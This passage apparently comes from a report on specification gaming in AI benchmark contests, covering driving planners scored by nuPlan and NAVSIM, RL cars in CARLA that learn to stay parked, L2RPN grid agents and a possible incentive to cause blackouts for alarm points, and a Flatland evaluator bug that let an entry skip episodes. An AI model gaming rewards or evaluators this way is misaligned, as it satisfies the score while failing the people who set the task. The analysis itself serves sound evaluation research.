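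Dauner and colleagues compared it with other planners on 1,118 scenarios:

| Planner | Closed-loop, reactive | Closed-loop, log replay | Open-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| IDM alone | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 50 | 53 | 82 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 54 | 50 | 86 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 92 | 93 | 84 |

The open-loop score of 42 is almost no evidence of safety. In one scene, IDM stays safely on the road but loses most of its open-loop score because it takes a different lane from the human driver. PDM-Open predicts the human's lane correctly, but when it controls the car, its small errors feed into its next prediction and it drifts off the road. Dauner and colleagues also cut IDM's maximum acceleration to a tenth of its original value. This improved its predictions of the human driver, raising its open-loop score from 38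 to 48, but made it drive worse, lowering its reactive closed-loop score from 77 to 54.

The closed-loop score of 93 is better evidence, but only about driving in 15-second scenes with perfect perception. The score also doesn't show that PDM-Closed never changes lanes. The planner avoids lane changes because a car between two lanes often collides in the simulator, and the metric penalizes collisions heavily.

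Still, PDM-Closed's gain looks like fair optimisation rather than a trick, because its method carries over to a simulator with a different scoring rule. Zimmerlin and colleagues explain that PDM-Lite, the planner that drove nearly the full distance on CARLA's validation routes, takes its design from PDM-Closed. PDM-Lite does have extra help, since it reads from the simulator which scenario is coming.

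PDM-Hybrid, the version built for the contest, keeps PDM-Closed's plan for the first two seconds and uses a small network, trained to imitate human drivers, to adjust the remaining six. nuPlan requires a controller that turns each plan into physically possible motion, partly, as Karnchanachari and colleagues write, to "prevent users from cheating". The controller uses only the first two seconds of a plan, so the network's adjustments don't change how the car drives, but they double the open-loop score from 42 to 84.

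On these figures, PDM-Closed alone would have averaged about 76. The submitted hybrid scored 90 and the next two teams scored 87 and 85, so the team probably won because of a part of the plan that the car never follows. If the contest was about driving, this part of the entry is specification gaming, because the gain disappears under either closed-loop measure. Gariboldi, Corno and Jin (2024), in *Hybrid Imitation-Learning Motion Planner for Urban Driving*, object that the human-like part isn't the path the car takes, though an organiser might want a human-like forecast for its own sake. Dauner and colleagues disclosed all of this and used the result to argue that open-loop scores should not be the main measure of planning.

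### Planning without looking

Open-loop tests had a worse problem on nuScenes, an older collection of driving recordings. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a simple network on the car's own motion, such as its past path and speed, without camera images or information about other road users. It performed about as well as planners that had both, and reduced the average distance from the human's path by about 20 percent.

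About three quarters of the nuScenes scenarios are simple straight driving, according to *NAVSIM* (2024), so a planner that continues its current motion is usually right. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) confirms Zhai and colleagues' finding with a similar network and also attributes it to the unbalanced data. Zhai and colleagues built their network to test the benchmark rather than to compete, but a planner with cameras can learn the same shortcut without its developers noticing.

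The shortcut fails in closed-loop driving. Zimmerlin and colleagues list Bench2Drive results for the same design, which successfully completed 0 percent of the routes and had a driving score of 18.05. UniAD, which uses cameras, successfully completed 16.36 percent.

### NAVSIM turns a planner's score into the contest's score

Several nuPlan winners later helped build NAVSIM, a benchmark whose 2024 contest drew 463 entries from 143 teams. An entry receives real sensor data and outputs a four-second plan. The simulator moves the car along that plan while other road users repeat their recorded movements. Unlike a pure open-loop test, this simulation can detect collisions, but the entry never has to react to the consequences of its plan.

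NAVSIM's developers removed scenes where driving straight on at constant speed scores above 80 out of 100, and that baseline's average score fell from 79 to 22. They also removed scenes where the human driver scores below 80, to filter out faulty labels.

The PDM score (PDMS) takes its name from the 2023 winner, because PDM-Closed used this kind of function to rank its candidate paths:

PDMS = NC · DAC · (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

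The no at-fault collisions score (NC) is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user, 0.5 if it causes one with a static object, and 1 otherwise. Drivable area compliance (DAC) is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area, and time to collision (TTC) is 0 if the car ever comes too close to a collision. C measures comfort. EP measures progress as the distance the car travels divided by a safe upper limit from PDM-Closed, capped at 1.

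Recent entries build this formula into their design. In *CLOVER*, Ang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict the evaluator's marks for 64 candidate paths, combine the predictions using the official formula and choose the path with the highest score. They warn that maximising a learned score directly can exploit its errors. In *FlowR2A*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in a network that generates paths to match a requested score. Without special precautions, requesting a higher score produced aggressive plans that broke safety limits to make more progress, and the actual results got worse. The highest-scoring paths are often very close to forbidden ones, so a small error can result in a forbidden path.

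### Excusing what the human driver did

NAVSIM's second version, which Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe, uses an extended score, EPDMS, that they took over from earlier work with small changes. It adds factors for driving direction (DDC) and traffic lights (TLC), and replaces the comfort mark with marks for lane keeping (LK) and two kinds of comfort (HC and EC):

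EPDMS = NC · DAC · DDC · TLC · (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16.

Cao and colleagues added a second stage, in which the entry plans again from artificial camera views near the point the human driver reached. Across 83 planners, the two-stage score explained 80 percent of the variation in nuPlan's closed-loop scores, compared with 70 percent for the best open-loop method. Of those planners, only the variants of PDM-Closed chose their paths by a score of this kind, so the correlation may be weaker among entries that optimise EPDMS.

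Cao and colleagues also excuse a violation if the human driver committed it in the same scene. Their example is a driver who briefly enters the opposite lane to get around an obstacle. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) gives the formula, which sets the entry's mark to 1 wherever the human's mark is 0, regardless of what the entry did.

Consider an invented case. A lorry blocks the lane, and the human driver passes it on the wrong side of the road and returns, with marks of 0 for driving direction and lane keeping. The nearest oncoming car is too far away to matter within four seconds. Three entries, with full marks for everything else, would score as follows:

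| Behaviour | Progress mark | EPDMS without the exemption | EPDMS with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits behind the lorry | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Passes and returns, like the human | 0.9 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Speeds up and stays in the oncoming lane | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The exemption stops the formula from penalising a sensible manoeuvre, but it also gives the best score to the car that never returns to its lane. The second stage wouldn't detect this, because its starting points lie within two metres to either side of the human's final position, and Cao and colleagues discarded any that break the direction rule. The wrong-lane car would therefore start again in the correct lane.

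Smaller violations create the opposite problem, because the exemption doesn't cover a driving-direction mark of 0.5. If the human strays slightly and gets 0.5, an entry that copies the manoeuvre loses half its score.

In principle, the rule could excuse a collision. That should rarely happen on navtest, NAVSIM's standard test set, because any scene where the human driver scored 0 for collisions would have fallen below the threshold of 80 and been excluded. Driving direction, traffic lights and lane keeping did not count towards that threshold, so scenes with those violations can remain. A narrower rule would excuse only as much wrong-side driving as the human needed.

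### Scoring above the human driver

On navtest the human driver's PDMS is 94.8. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TerraTransfer++*, published in October, report 95.5 for a camera-based planner that learned to drive in simulation without human examples. Their comparison, with the result for CLOVER added, looks like this:

| Planner | PDMS on navtest |
|---|---|
| TransFuser | 84.0 |
| PDM-Closed (exact positions given) | 89.1 |
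| CLOVER | 94.5 |
| Human driver | 94.8 |
| DriveZero-Scale | 95.3 |
| TerraTransfer++ | 95.5 |

The rise from 84.0 is real progress at choosing four-second plans that avoid collisions and stay on the road. The lead over the human is weaker evidence of better driving, because TerraTransfer++ can beat the human just by covering more ground in four seconds, and the human may have had good reasons to go slower. A human with full marks for safety and comfort would score 94.8 with a progress mark of 87.5. TerraTransfer++ has a time-to-collision mark of only 92.2, so by the formula its progress mark must be at least 97.

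DriveZero-Scale scored 97.3 on time-to-collision, meaning it came too close to a collision in 2.7 percent of scenes. TerraTransfer++ did so in 7.8 percent of scenes but has a higher total score.

The test is also far too short to compare a planner's safety with a human driver's. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) reports that Navtest has 12,146 scenes, which at four seconds each total 13.5 hours. Xiong and colleagues put the human collision rate in the United States at about one per 16,000 hours. *S2Planner* (2026) points out that NAVSIM's first version has no standard validation set. This makes it easy to overfit to the test scenes, so even the order of the leading entries is uncertain.

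Closed-loop tests can mislead too. Xiong and colleagues also used HUGSim, a closed-loop benchmark with realistic camera images. In its hardest scenarios, other vehicles sometimes hit the tested car no matter what it does. A policy that only accelerates straight ahead scored 0.227 there, more than any policy that reacts to traffic. Their own policy scored 0.162 because it waited for oncoming vehicles.

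### Rewards that teach a car not to drive

In all these planners, people decided how to use the metric, but reinforcement learning leaves that to the program. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained cars in CARLA with an older reward that gives points at every moment for the right speed, position and direction. At a red light the right speed is zero, so a waiting car gets full points for speed. Some cars learned to stay put when the light turned green and wait for the next red. Many later stopped doing this, but the fully trained cars still slowed down before green lights.

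When Jaeger and colleagues had the program learn from larger batches of experience, it settled into staying parked on many routes, since a parked car keeps a good position and direction. The average driving score fell from 34 to 2. Unlike the stopping rules in the CARLA challenge, these exploits were found by a learning algorithm.

Their replacement pays for distance only:

reward at each step = (share of the route just completed) × (soft penalties) − T.

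The planner earns points in proportion to its progress, up to 100 for a whole route, so waiting earns nothing. Soft penalties, for infractions such as speeding, multiply the reward by a factor of at most 1. A collision ends the run and subtracts T = 1 point. T has to be small because a planner early in training that usually crashes within the first T percent of a route would score higher by not moving.

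A perfect drive earns the maximum under both this reward and CARLA's driving score, but the two give imperfect cars different incentives. The car in the earlier example has cleanly completed 90 percent of its route and may hit a pedestrian if it goes on. Under CARLA's score, stopping is better if the probability of a collision is above 0.2. Under the new reward, the car keeps its 90 points, gains 10 by finishing and loses 1 by colliding at once, so going on is better unless that probability is above 0.91. The new reward removes the incentive to park but encourages recklessness near the end of a route.

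CaRL drove much better than the older method. It had far fewer collisions with pedestrians and, after training on 300 million samples, scored 64 for driving on routes of one to two kilometres, compared with 22 for the older method. On nuPlan with log replay, it scored 91.3, against 92.8 for PDM-Closed. Because nuPlan's scenarios continue after the car has finished its route, Jaeger and colleagues had to add a small reward for every moment without a major infraction. A parked car could earn that reward too, but CaRL completed 94.4 percent of the distance.

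### Training on the metric in the Waymo challenges

Entrants in the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge try to build simulated road users that behave like real ones. They are ranked by a "realism meta-metric", a weighted combination of scores for movement, interaction and use of the road. *RLFTSim* (2026) describes a model trained with that metric as its reward. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning and compares its results on the 2025 leaderboard. These papers show that researchers train directly on the contest metric, but not that any official winner did.

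Such training can improve one score at the expense of another. In *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving* (2024), a penalty for collisions improved the collision score but increased the distance from the recorded paths. Training this way also passes any mistakes in the metric on to the model. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) reports that the organisers corrected the collision and off-road calculations in December 2023, which raised most of those scores. A model trained on the earlier version would have learned from the faulty calculation.

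### How far the competitor's defence goes

Competitors can reasonably answer the charge of gaming by pointing out that organisers publish a metric so that teams will optimise it. A team that ignored the formula would have to guess what the organisers wanted, and hiding its use would be no more virtuous than using it openly. NAVSIM's developers even adopted the scoring method of PDM-Closed, the winning planner. On this view, PDM-Closed optimised the metric as intended, and the organisers are responsible for any flaw in the formula.

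That defence covers the team's conduct, and it works best when a higher score requires better driving. It is weaker for PDM-Hybrid. The team broke no rule, but its extra points came from waypoints that have no effect on the car, so those points don't measure how the car drives.

The defence doesn't cover later claims based on the score. Once a team has used PDMS to choose its training examples, its model and its final path, a high PDMS mainly shows that the optimisation worked. To show that the car is safer than a human driver, the team would need a measure it had not used in development, and many more hours of driving in traffic that reacts to the car.

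## Goals that power-grid competitors could ignore

Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) is a series of contests that the French grid operator RTE and its partners have run since 2019. Competitors submit agents, which are programs that control a simulated electricity grid and try to prevent blackouts. The organisers also wanted the grid to run efficiently, but their early scoring rules gave much more credit for avoiding blackouts, and most teams focused almost entirely on that. Efficiency became a neglected goal, one that organisers state and score but weight too lightly for competitors to pursue. Unlike the planner teams, which fitted their software closely to the whole metric, the grid teams passed up some of the available points.

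### How the simulated grid fails

Every power line has a thermal limit. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that an overloaded line heats up and can sag dangerously close to the ground, so disconnecting it is often better than letting it suffer permanent damage. Nobody can direct electricity from a particular power station to a particular customer. When a line goes out of service, physics determines how its power spreads over the remaining lines.

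Suppose three identical lines bring 300 megawatts into a city. Each can carry 120 megawatts and normally carries 100. If a storm cuts one line, the other two carry 150 each. After about 15 minutes, the protection equipment disconnects one of them, and the last line gets all 300 megawatts and fails too. This sequence is called a cascading failure. The simulation stops with a "game over" as soon as any customer loses supply.

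An agent can prevent this in two ways. It can change the grid's topology by switching lines or rearranging the connections inside a substation, which reroutes some of the power at almost no cost. It can also redispatch, which means changing how much each power station produces, but the grid operator has to pay for this. In the example, an extra 80 megawatts from a station inside the city would bring the two remaining lines down to 110 megawatts each.

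Agents act every five simulated minutes. Since 2020 the contests have used Grid2Op, a simulation platform that RTE developed. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2022) reports that the grid grew from 20 lines in 2019 to 186 in 2022. An agent can now choose from more than 70,000 topology changes.

L2RPN's organisers compare every entry with a baseline agent that does nothing. This agent does better than one might expect, because the grid needs no help most of the time and a random change usually does harm. The organisers' slides show that they chose the ten test scenarios of 2019 so that the do-nothing agent would finish two of them.

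### The 2019 rule and what teams did with it

Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers*, describe the first scoring rule. At each time step, every line below its limit earns

1 − (load / limit)²,

and an overloaded line earns nothing. The scenario score adds up these marks over all lines and time steps, but a blackout at any point reduces it to zero.

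Reducing the load on a line from 90 to 80 percent of its limit raises its score from 0.19 to 0.36, while going from 30 to 20 percent adds only 0.05. The rule therefore rewards an agent for relieving heavily loaded lines all day, even when none of them is about to fail. The organisers wanted this because it cuts energy losses, slows the ageing of equipment and leaves spare capacity.

One blackout was enough to keep a team from winning. Both prizewinners were among the three teams that got through all ten test scenarios. Marot and colleagues noticed that most agents acted rarely, and inferred that the teams had made sure their agents survived but had hardly tried to optimise the flows beyond that.

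An "oracle" given the future of each scenario provided a benchmark for how much better the teams could have done. It tried thousands of grid configurations and found the best permitted path through them, changing the configuration every two or three time steps on average. On a scale where 0 is the score of the do-nothing agent with blackouts switched off and 100 is the oracle's score, the winner, Geirina's "Lebron James", averages 72 over the ten scenarios, ranging from 47 to 93. Another entry, Smart Dispatcher, averages 43.

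The winner did better on the second goal than its few actions suggest. It acted only when a line passed 80 percent of its limit, but the formula gives most credit for relieving busy lines, so an agent that prevents overloads probably also earns many of the efficiency points.

Smart Dispatcher did try to optimise all the time. It made frequent changes, switching back and forth erratically when the grid was heavily loaded, and Marot and colleagues suspect that some of these changes caused overloads. It also failed one test scenario. At least for this team, working on the second goal seems to have hurt the first.

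The formula was also a poor training signal. A line at 101 percent of its limit and a line at 150 percent both score zero, so a learning program gets no credit for reducing an overload until the overload is gone. The second-placed team, Learning RL, replaced the official score with its own reward, which heavily penalised overloads.

### Eighty points for survival, twenty for efficiency

The organisers of the 2020 NeurIPS contest made the balance between the goals explicit. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) lists four fixed points on the scoring scale. An immediate blackout scores −100, the do-nothing agent's result scores 0, completing a scenario scores 80, and completing it at 20 percent lower operating cost scores 100. The leaderboard score is the average over 24 week-long scenarios.

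| Improvement in one scenario | Scenario points | Leaderboard points |
|---|---|---|
| From an immediate blackout to the do-nothing result | 100 | 4.2 |
| From the do-nothing result to completion | 80 | 3.3 |
| From completion to completion with full cost savings | 20 | 0.8 |

Nobody won the last 20 points in any scenario. The contest had two tracks. In the robustness track an "opponent" program disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times, and in the adaptability track the share of renewable energy varied. The same four teams led both:

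| Team | Robustness | Adaptability |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 59.26 | 51.06 |
| Huawei and two universities | 46.89 | 49.32 |
| State Grid of China | 44.62 | 49.26 |
| Geirina | 43.16 | 42.70 |

It is hard to attribute everything to the small weight when the margins were this narrow. In the adaptability track, second and third place were 0.06 points apart, so 1.5 more scenario points for State Grid in a single week would have changed the order. Full savings in three scenarios would have put either team ahead of Baidu.

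But survival still offered more points. In nine of the 24 robustness scenarios, no agent survived to the end, and finishing any one of them was worth up to 3.3 leaderboard points. The organisers later judged that at least two of the nine had been nearly impossible. Baidu gained about ten points in the last days of the contest by training its agent with an evolutionary method, which made it better at surviving.

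Saving money also carried a risk. Suppose that extra actions could earn all 20 efficiency points in a scenario, but with probability p they cause a blackout that leaves the agent with the do-nothing score of 0. The gamble pays if

100 · (1 − p) > 80,

which means p below 0.2. If the savings are worth only 5 points, p has to be below 0.06. A team that doesn't know how risky its extra actions are does better to leave them out.

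Each entry also had only 30 minutes of computing time for its evaluation, and any that took longer scored −100. Continuous optimisation would have required many more simulations.

The leading agents fit this account. They all do nothing unless a line is close to its limit. Baidu rewarded its agent only for how long it survived, and no participant used the multi-objective rewards that Grid2Op offers. Marot and colleagues were unsure how hard the efficiency task was and how large an incentive it needed.

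Under this report's definition, this is a neglected goal, not specification gaming. The teams earned their points by keeping the power on, which the organisers wanted most, and their gains would also show up under any other sensible measure of grid survival.

### What the published code adds

In Grid2Op's published scoring code for 2020, the 80-point step exists only in scenarios where the do-nothing agent fails. Where the do-nothing agent succeeds, a competitor that completes the scenario at the same cost scores 0 and can score higher only by lowering the cost.

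This surprised at least one competitor, who reported on the practice contest's forum that they had finished a scenario without a blackout and scored −0.0 (djmax008, 2020, *0 Score Issue*). An organiser replied that this was not a bug, because the agent had done no better than one that does nothing. The same user name later appears in fourth place on both tracks, so a leading competitor knew how the cost score worked.

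In a scenario that the do-nothing agent survived, full savings would be worth 4.2 leaderboard points, more than rescuing a scenario in which it failed. If nobody earned efficiency points, the do-nothing agent survived at most six scenarios, because Baidu's average of 59.26 requires at least 18 in which it failed.

The code may also contain an error that made the top of the scale unreachable. It is supposed to calculate energy losses as production minus consumption, but it reads the consumption data for both. The losses therefore come out as zero, and the 100-point mark sits at a cost of zero instead of 20 percent below the reference. An agent that really did cut its costs by 20 percent would then get 84 points, or 0.17 extra on the leaderboard. (The same line leaves out the price of energy, which the other marks include, so correcting the data alone might not repair it.)

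The published file may differ from the version that ranked the entries in 2020. If the contest used this calculation, the teams neglected a goal that the scoring software gave almost no weight. The break-even risk in the earlier example would then fall from 20 percent to under 5 percent.

Partial credit, however, was generous. The cost of a blackout depends on how much electricity customers still needed, so an agent that fails on Saturday scores more than one that fails on Tuesday. Only 15 scenarios were completed by any agent. Even if Baidu completed all of them, they account for only 50 of its 59 points, so at least nine points came from scenarios it failed. Scoring could be harsh around zero, where an agent could lose up to 20 scenario points by failing only a few time steps earlier than the do-nothing agent.

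### Short action lists, simulation and unfamiliar attacks

Every leading team cut the 70,000 possible topology changes down to a list of at most 1,000. All of the top ten agents on both tracks also used Grid2Op's simulate function, which predicts what an action would do to the current state of the grid, before acting. Huawei's team came second on the adaptability track with a program that simulated an ordered list of 200 actions and used no reinforcement learning.

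A short list of actions that keeps a new grid scenario running is fair optimisation, although it may not transfer to a different grid. The organisers provided the function that agents used to check actions, human operators check theirs in the same way, and the agents still didn't know about future demand or line failures. Marot and colleagues say that this approach limits what machine learning added, and someone who hoped the contest would produce learned grid operators might see it as a shortcut.

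One team, UN_aiGridOp, overfit. It had won a separate prize for openly shared submissions during the feedback phase, but lost about 10 points when the organisers ran its agent on the hidden test scenarios. The other leading teams kept their order and scored similarly in both phases.

A comparison with an earlier contest in 2020, which the organisers held for the WCCI conference, shows more clearly how much an agent depends on the conditions of its own contest. The only difference was that the earlier contest had no opponent cutting lines.

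| Agent | WCCI scenarios, no opponent | NeurIPS scenarios, with opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu's NeurIPS agent | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| Huawei's NeurIPS agent | 63.97 | 52.42 |
| State Grid's NeurIPS agent | 73.73 | 45.00 |
| zenghsh3, second at WCCI | 58.21 | 19.10 |
| Baseline that only reconnects lines | 25.75 | 10.76 |
| Do-nothing agent | 0 | 0 |

The WCCI runner-up lost two thirds of its score once an opponent began to cut lines. The organisers credit the newer agents' resilience to training with an opponent, though those agents also used different methods. The older contest didn't require agents to resist attacks, so the runner-up's drop isn't evidence of gaming. Pan and colleagues (2021) designed attacks specifically against winning L2RPN agents and found that the agents were vulnerable.

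One detail of the WCCI contest might suggest misconduct. L2RPN's *Competitions* page describes its final table as covering participants who beat the do-nothing agent and were "complying with the rules of the competition". It doesn't name an excluded entry, a broken rule or a reason for exclusion. The wording is compatible with an exploit, but also with something as ordinary as a missed code-submission requirement, so it isn't evidence that anyone gamed the score.

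### An alarm that counts only if the grid fails

In 2021 the organisers added a goal that competitors could not ignore if they wanted to do well. Grid operators won't hand over control to software soon, so an agent should tell them when it is about to lose control. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest in which agents could send an alarm naming one of three areas of the grid.

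An alarm scores highest when the agent sends it 35 minutes before a blackout. The score falls the further the alarm is from that time, reaching zero if it comes more than an hour ahead or in the last ten minutes. Naming the wrong area reduces the score by a third. The alarm part of the total score is 100 if no blackout happens, between 0 and 100 if one happens after a valid warning, and −200 if one happens without a valid warning.

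Each alarm uses one unit of an "attention budget", which represents the operator's patience and keeps an agent from sending alarms all the time. The budget recovers by 1.5 units a day and can't exceed 3. An agent that blindly sent 1.5 alarms a day would cover 75 minutes of each day, about 5 percent of the time, so it would gain little by guessing.

The written rule and the software differ slightly in how they score an alarm's timing. In the paper's formula, the score falls linearly on either side of 35 minutes. An alarm 40 minutes ahead that names the wrong area would earn about 54 under that formula, but the published results give 64. The published score fits the quadratic curve in Grid2Op's alarm reward, a separate function that competitors could use for training.

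The total is 0.7 times the operation score plus 0.3 times the alarm score, and Grid2Op's code for 2021 takes the operation score unchanged from 2020. The five best entries were:

| Entry | Total | Operation | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xd_silly | 57.45 | 59.80 | 51.94 |
| SupremaciaChina | 47.63 | 54.69 | 31.17 |
| Maze-RL | 46.81 | 54.18 | 29.61 |
| IndigoSix | 33.75 | 45.57 | 6.17 |
| lujixiang | 27.90 | 42.21 | −5.50 |

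The order is the same in all three columns, partly because each completed scenario also earns full alarm marks. But the alarms themselves mattered a lot. Xd_silly completed 16 of its 24 scenarios. If it had never sent an alarm, its 16 marks of 100 and eight of −200 would have cancelled out, leaving it in third place with a total of 41.9. Under this rule, cost savings could add at most 14 points to a completed scenario, while sending a perfect warning rather than none added 90 points to a failed one.

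### Could it pay to fail on purpose?

An agent could exploit a large reward for predicting failure, because it can predict a blackout perfectly by causing it. It could send an alarm, wait 35 minutes, and let an overloaded line fail.

This never beats a certain success. Completing a scenario without cost savings is worth 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 100, or 86 points, and a blackout with a perfect alarm is worth less than that. But an agent in trouble doesn't have a certain success to choose. Let s be its operation score if the grid fails now, and q the probability that carrying on leads to a blackout it can't warn of in time. To keep the calculation simple, assume that such a blackout would come soon, so that s hardly changes, and that otherwise the agent finishes. The two options are worth

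- 0.7s + 30 for a planned failure with a perfect alarm;
- 86 · (1 − q) + (0.7s − 60) · q for carrying on.

The planned failure has the higher expected score when

q > (56 − 0.7s) / (146 − 0.7s).

| Operation score if the grid fails now | Risk above which a planned failure pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 38% |
| 40 | 24% |
| 70 | 7% |

A score of 70 corresponds to roughly a day before the end of the week, if the do-nothing agent fails near the start. The alarm bonus created an incentive for planned failure, similar to the incentive of the CARLA car that has driven 90 percent of its route. A planned failure would have made no sense under the 2020 score, since every extra hour of supply reduced the cost of the blackout.

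The incentive to fail on purpose was probably too weak to matter in practice. Xd_silly had three blackouts without a valid warning in about 132 simulated days, or 2.3 percent per day. With one day left, it would have gained from failing on purpose only if it could recognise that the day was about three times as dangerous as average. An agent that can recognise danger that well can usually send an honest alarm and keep trying. If it survives, it has lost one unit of attention budget.

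An agent that failed on purpose would also have had to choose its method with some care. Grid2Op's *Opponent Modeling* page notes that causing a "game over" is really easy, for example by disconnecting every line that supplies a customer. But the alarm reward for training gives the lowest score to a blackout that doesn't begin with a line tripping. If the contest's own alarm score had the same check, the agent couldn't have just disconnected a customer and would have had to let an overload continue until a line tripped.

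Marot and colleagues checked the failed scenarios of the two best entries and saw no sign of an agent failing deliberately to improve its alarm score. The published descriptions of both agents support this. Xd_silly searched for sequences of up to four actions and raised an alarm only when none of them would remove the overload. SupremaciaChina combined fixed rules with a learned model of when an alarm was appropriate. Its last alarm sometimes came at the right moment because it had run out of attention budget and couldn't send another, which the organisers described as luck. They didn't publish a similar check of the lower-ranked entries, so the finding covers only two agents.

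Their own experiments show how well a bad operator can do on the alarm part. They gave the do-nothing agent a rule: send an alarm if one line is out of service and another is overloaded. It sent valid alarms in 14 of 24 scenarios. When they added a check of what would happen if the opponent cut another line, the number rose to 21. A more capable agent that searched for remedies managed only 10 with the first rule and 13 with the added check. The do-nothing agent's failures have simple causes that are easy to foresee, while the capable agent solves those problems and fails on harder ones.

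Failing predictably was not a winning strategy, because operation made up 70 percent of the total score. If all 21 of those alarms had been perfect, the do-nothing agent would have had an alarm score of 62.5, above Xd_silly's 51.94 on other scenarios. But its operation score is zero by definition, so its total could not have been higher than about 19, well below fifth place.

### How the goals changed in 2022 and 2023

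The 2022 edition moved to a nearly carbon-free grid with batteries. Its score combines the costs of energy losses, the agent's actions and blackouts, and the do-nothing agent again scores zero. Serré and colleagues, who wrote before the results were in, say a blackout costs so much more than losses or actions that an agent that finishes a scenario always scores higher than one that fails it. In Grid2Op's code, the 2022 score builds on the 2020 version with a new cost function, so the organisers kept survival as the dominant goal.

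The example agent that the organisers gave to competitors was also trained only to survive. Its reward was the share of the scenario it survived, with nothing for saving energy or money. Of the thresholds tested, the agent did best when it waited to intervene until the busiest line reached 99 percent of its limit. It scored 26.80 on the test scenarios. The agent was a deliberately modest starting point, but it suggests that even the organisers found it natural to start with survival alone. L2RPN Baselines' *External Contributions* page lists Maze-RL, which came third in 2021, as the winner.

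Grid2Op (2023) lists three parts of the 2023 score: 60 percent for operation, 25 percent for warnings, now called alerts, and 15 percent for renewable energy use. Because renewable energy is scored separately, an agent can't reach a top score on survival alone. The older efficiency goal counted for less than before. If the 20-point step for cost savings remained in the operation score, its share of the total fell from 20 points in 2020 to 14 in 2021 and 12 in 2023.

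The penalty for poor warnings grew. An unannounced blackout took 60 points off a scenario's total in 2021, whereas the alert mark can fall to −300, which takes off 75. Grid2Op's alert reward for training scores an agent after each attack on a line and deducts points if the agent raised an alert and then survived. This discourages false alarms, but it also penalises an agent that correctly recognises a dangerous situation and then gets the grid through it.

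## Faults in simulators and scoring software

An evaluator fault is a counting error in the scoring software that makes the score differ from what the organisers' own rule would give. The grid contest's published code appears to have one, which makes energy losses come out as zero. A simulator fault is a flaw in the simulated world that lets something work when it would fail in reality. Log replay has one, since a replayed car will drive into a tested car that brakes.

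Organisers can usually repair a fault in the scoring software by correcting the code and rescoring the old entries, because the published rule stays the same. Repairing a simulator fault requires better data or a better model of the world, and by then competitors may have built their entries around the faulty simulator.

### Skipped episodes in Flatland

Flatland is a contest for programs that direct trains around a simulated rail network. Swiss Federal Railways developed it with AIcrowd, which hosts machine-learning contests, to find better ways of rescheduling traffic after a breakdown. Laurent, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Flatland Competition 2020*, give the scoring rule. At every time step, each train that hasn't reached its station costs the entry one point, whether it is moving, standing still or waiting to enter the network. An episode, meaning one run on one network, ends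 when every train has arrived or after

8 · (w + h + n/c)

time steps, where w and h are the width and height of the grid, n is the number of trains and c the number of cities. In the early rounds, an episode's score was the total penalty as a share of the largest possible one, so it ran from −1, if no train arrived, to just below 0.

In summer 2020, a participant with the user name student asked on the contest's forum why a reinforcement-learning entry had disappeared from the top of the leaderboard. An organiser replied that a bug in the evaluator had let the entry skip to the next episode without finishing the current one. The entry scored very high because it collected few penalties, but only a small share of its trains arrived.

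On a 30-by-30 grid with ten trains and two cities, the time limit is 520 steps. A hypothetical honest entry whose trains take 130 steps on average would score −0.25. An entry that skips ahead after 26 steps, with no train at its station, would score higher, at −0.05, assuming the evaluator divided the penalties by the full time limit.

The organisers fixed the bug and re-evaluated the entry. AIcrowd's forum index dates the last reply in the thread to 9 July 2020, four months before the contest closed, so the false score did not affect the final ranking. The fix was probably a change to AIcrowd's evaluator code that prevents a new episode from starting before the previous one is done.

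The organiser believed that the entrant had used the bug "without ill intent", and there is a plausible innocent explanation. Trains in Flatland can't reverse, so two that meet head-on stay stuck for the rest of the episode. Entries had eight hours to run 400 episodes, an average of 72 seconds each, and many ran out of time. A developer might well have programmed the entry to abandon hopeless episodes to save time, without knowing that the evaluator would then stop counting penalties.

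The entry gamed the contest even if the developer did it by accident, because too few trains arrived to justify its high score. The robot arm that flipped the Lego block had no intent to cheat either. The word "gaming" does suggest blame, so one could reserve it for deliberate acts, but the organisers would still have had to correct the score. Intent matters when they decide what to do about the developer, such as whether to impose a ban.

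Unlike the parked cars in CARLA, which scored well under the published formula, the Flatland entry scored well only under a faulty version of its formula. Its high score disappeared once the evaluator applied the correct one.

The bug would have given entries a bigger advantage in the second round. Entries then earned between 0 and 1 point per episode and could attempt as many episodes as they could fit into eight hours, so skipping would have given nearly full marks for each one and left time for more. But AIcrowd also added a check for that round that stopped the evaluation if an average of fewer than 25 percent of trains reached their stations over ten episodes. The announcement doesn't connect this check with the bug. The check would have caught an entry that skipped everything, but not one that brought in a third of its trains and then skipped the rest.

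### Simulated signal and real background

Flavours of Physics, a contest on Kaggle, had a simulator fault that its organisers knew about and tried to guard against. LHCb, one of the experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, ran the contest from July to October 2015, and 673 teams took part. It offered $15,000 for the top three, according to CERN Courier's *LHCb awards physics prizes for its Kaggle competition* (2016). Competitors had to pick out, from records of particle collisions, those in which a tau lepton, a heavy relative of the electron, decays into three muons. The standard theory of particle physics predicts that this decay almost never happens, so observing it would be a major discovery.

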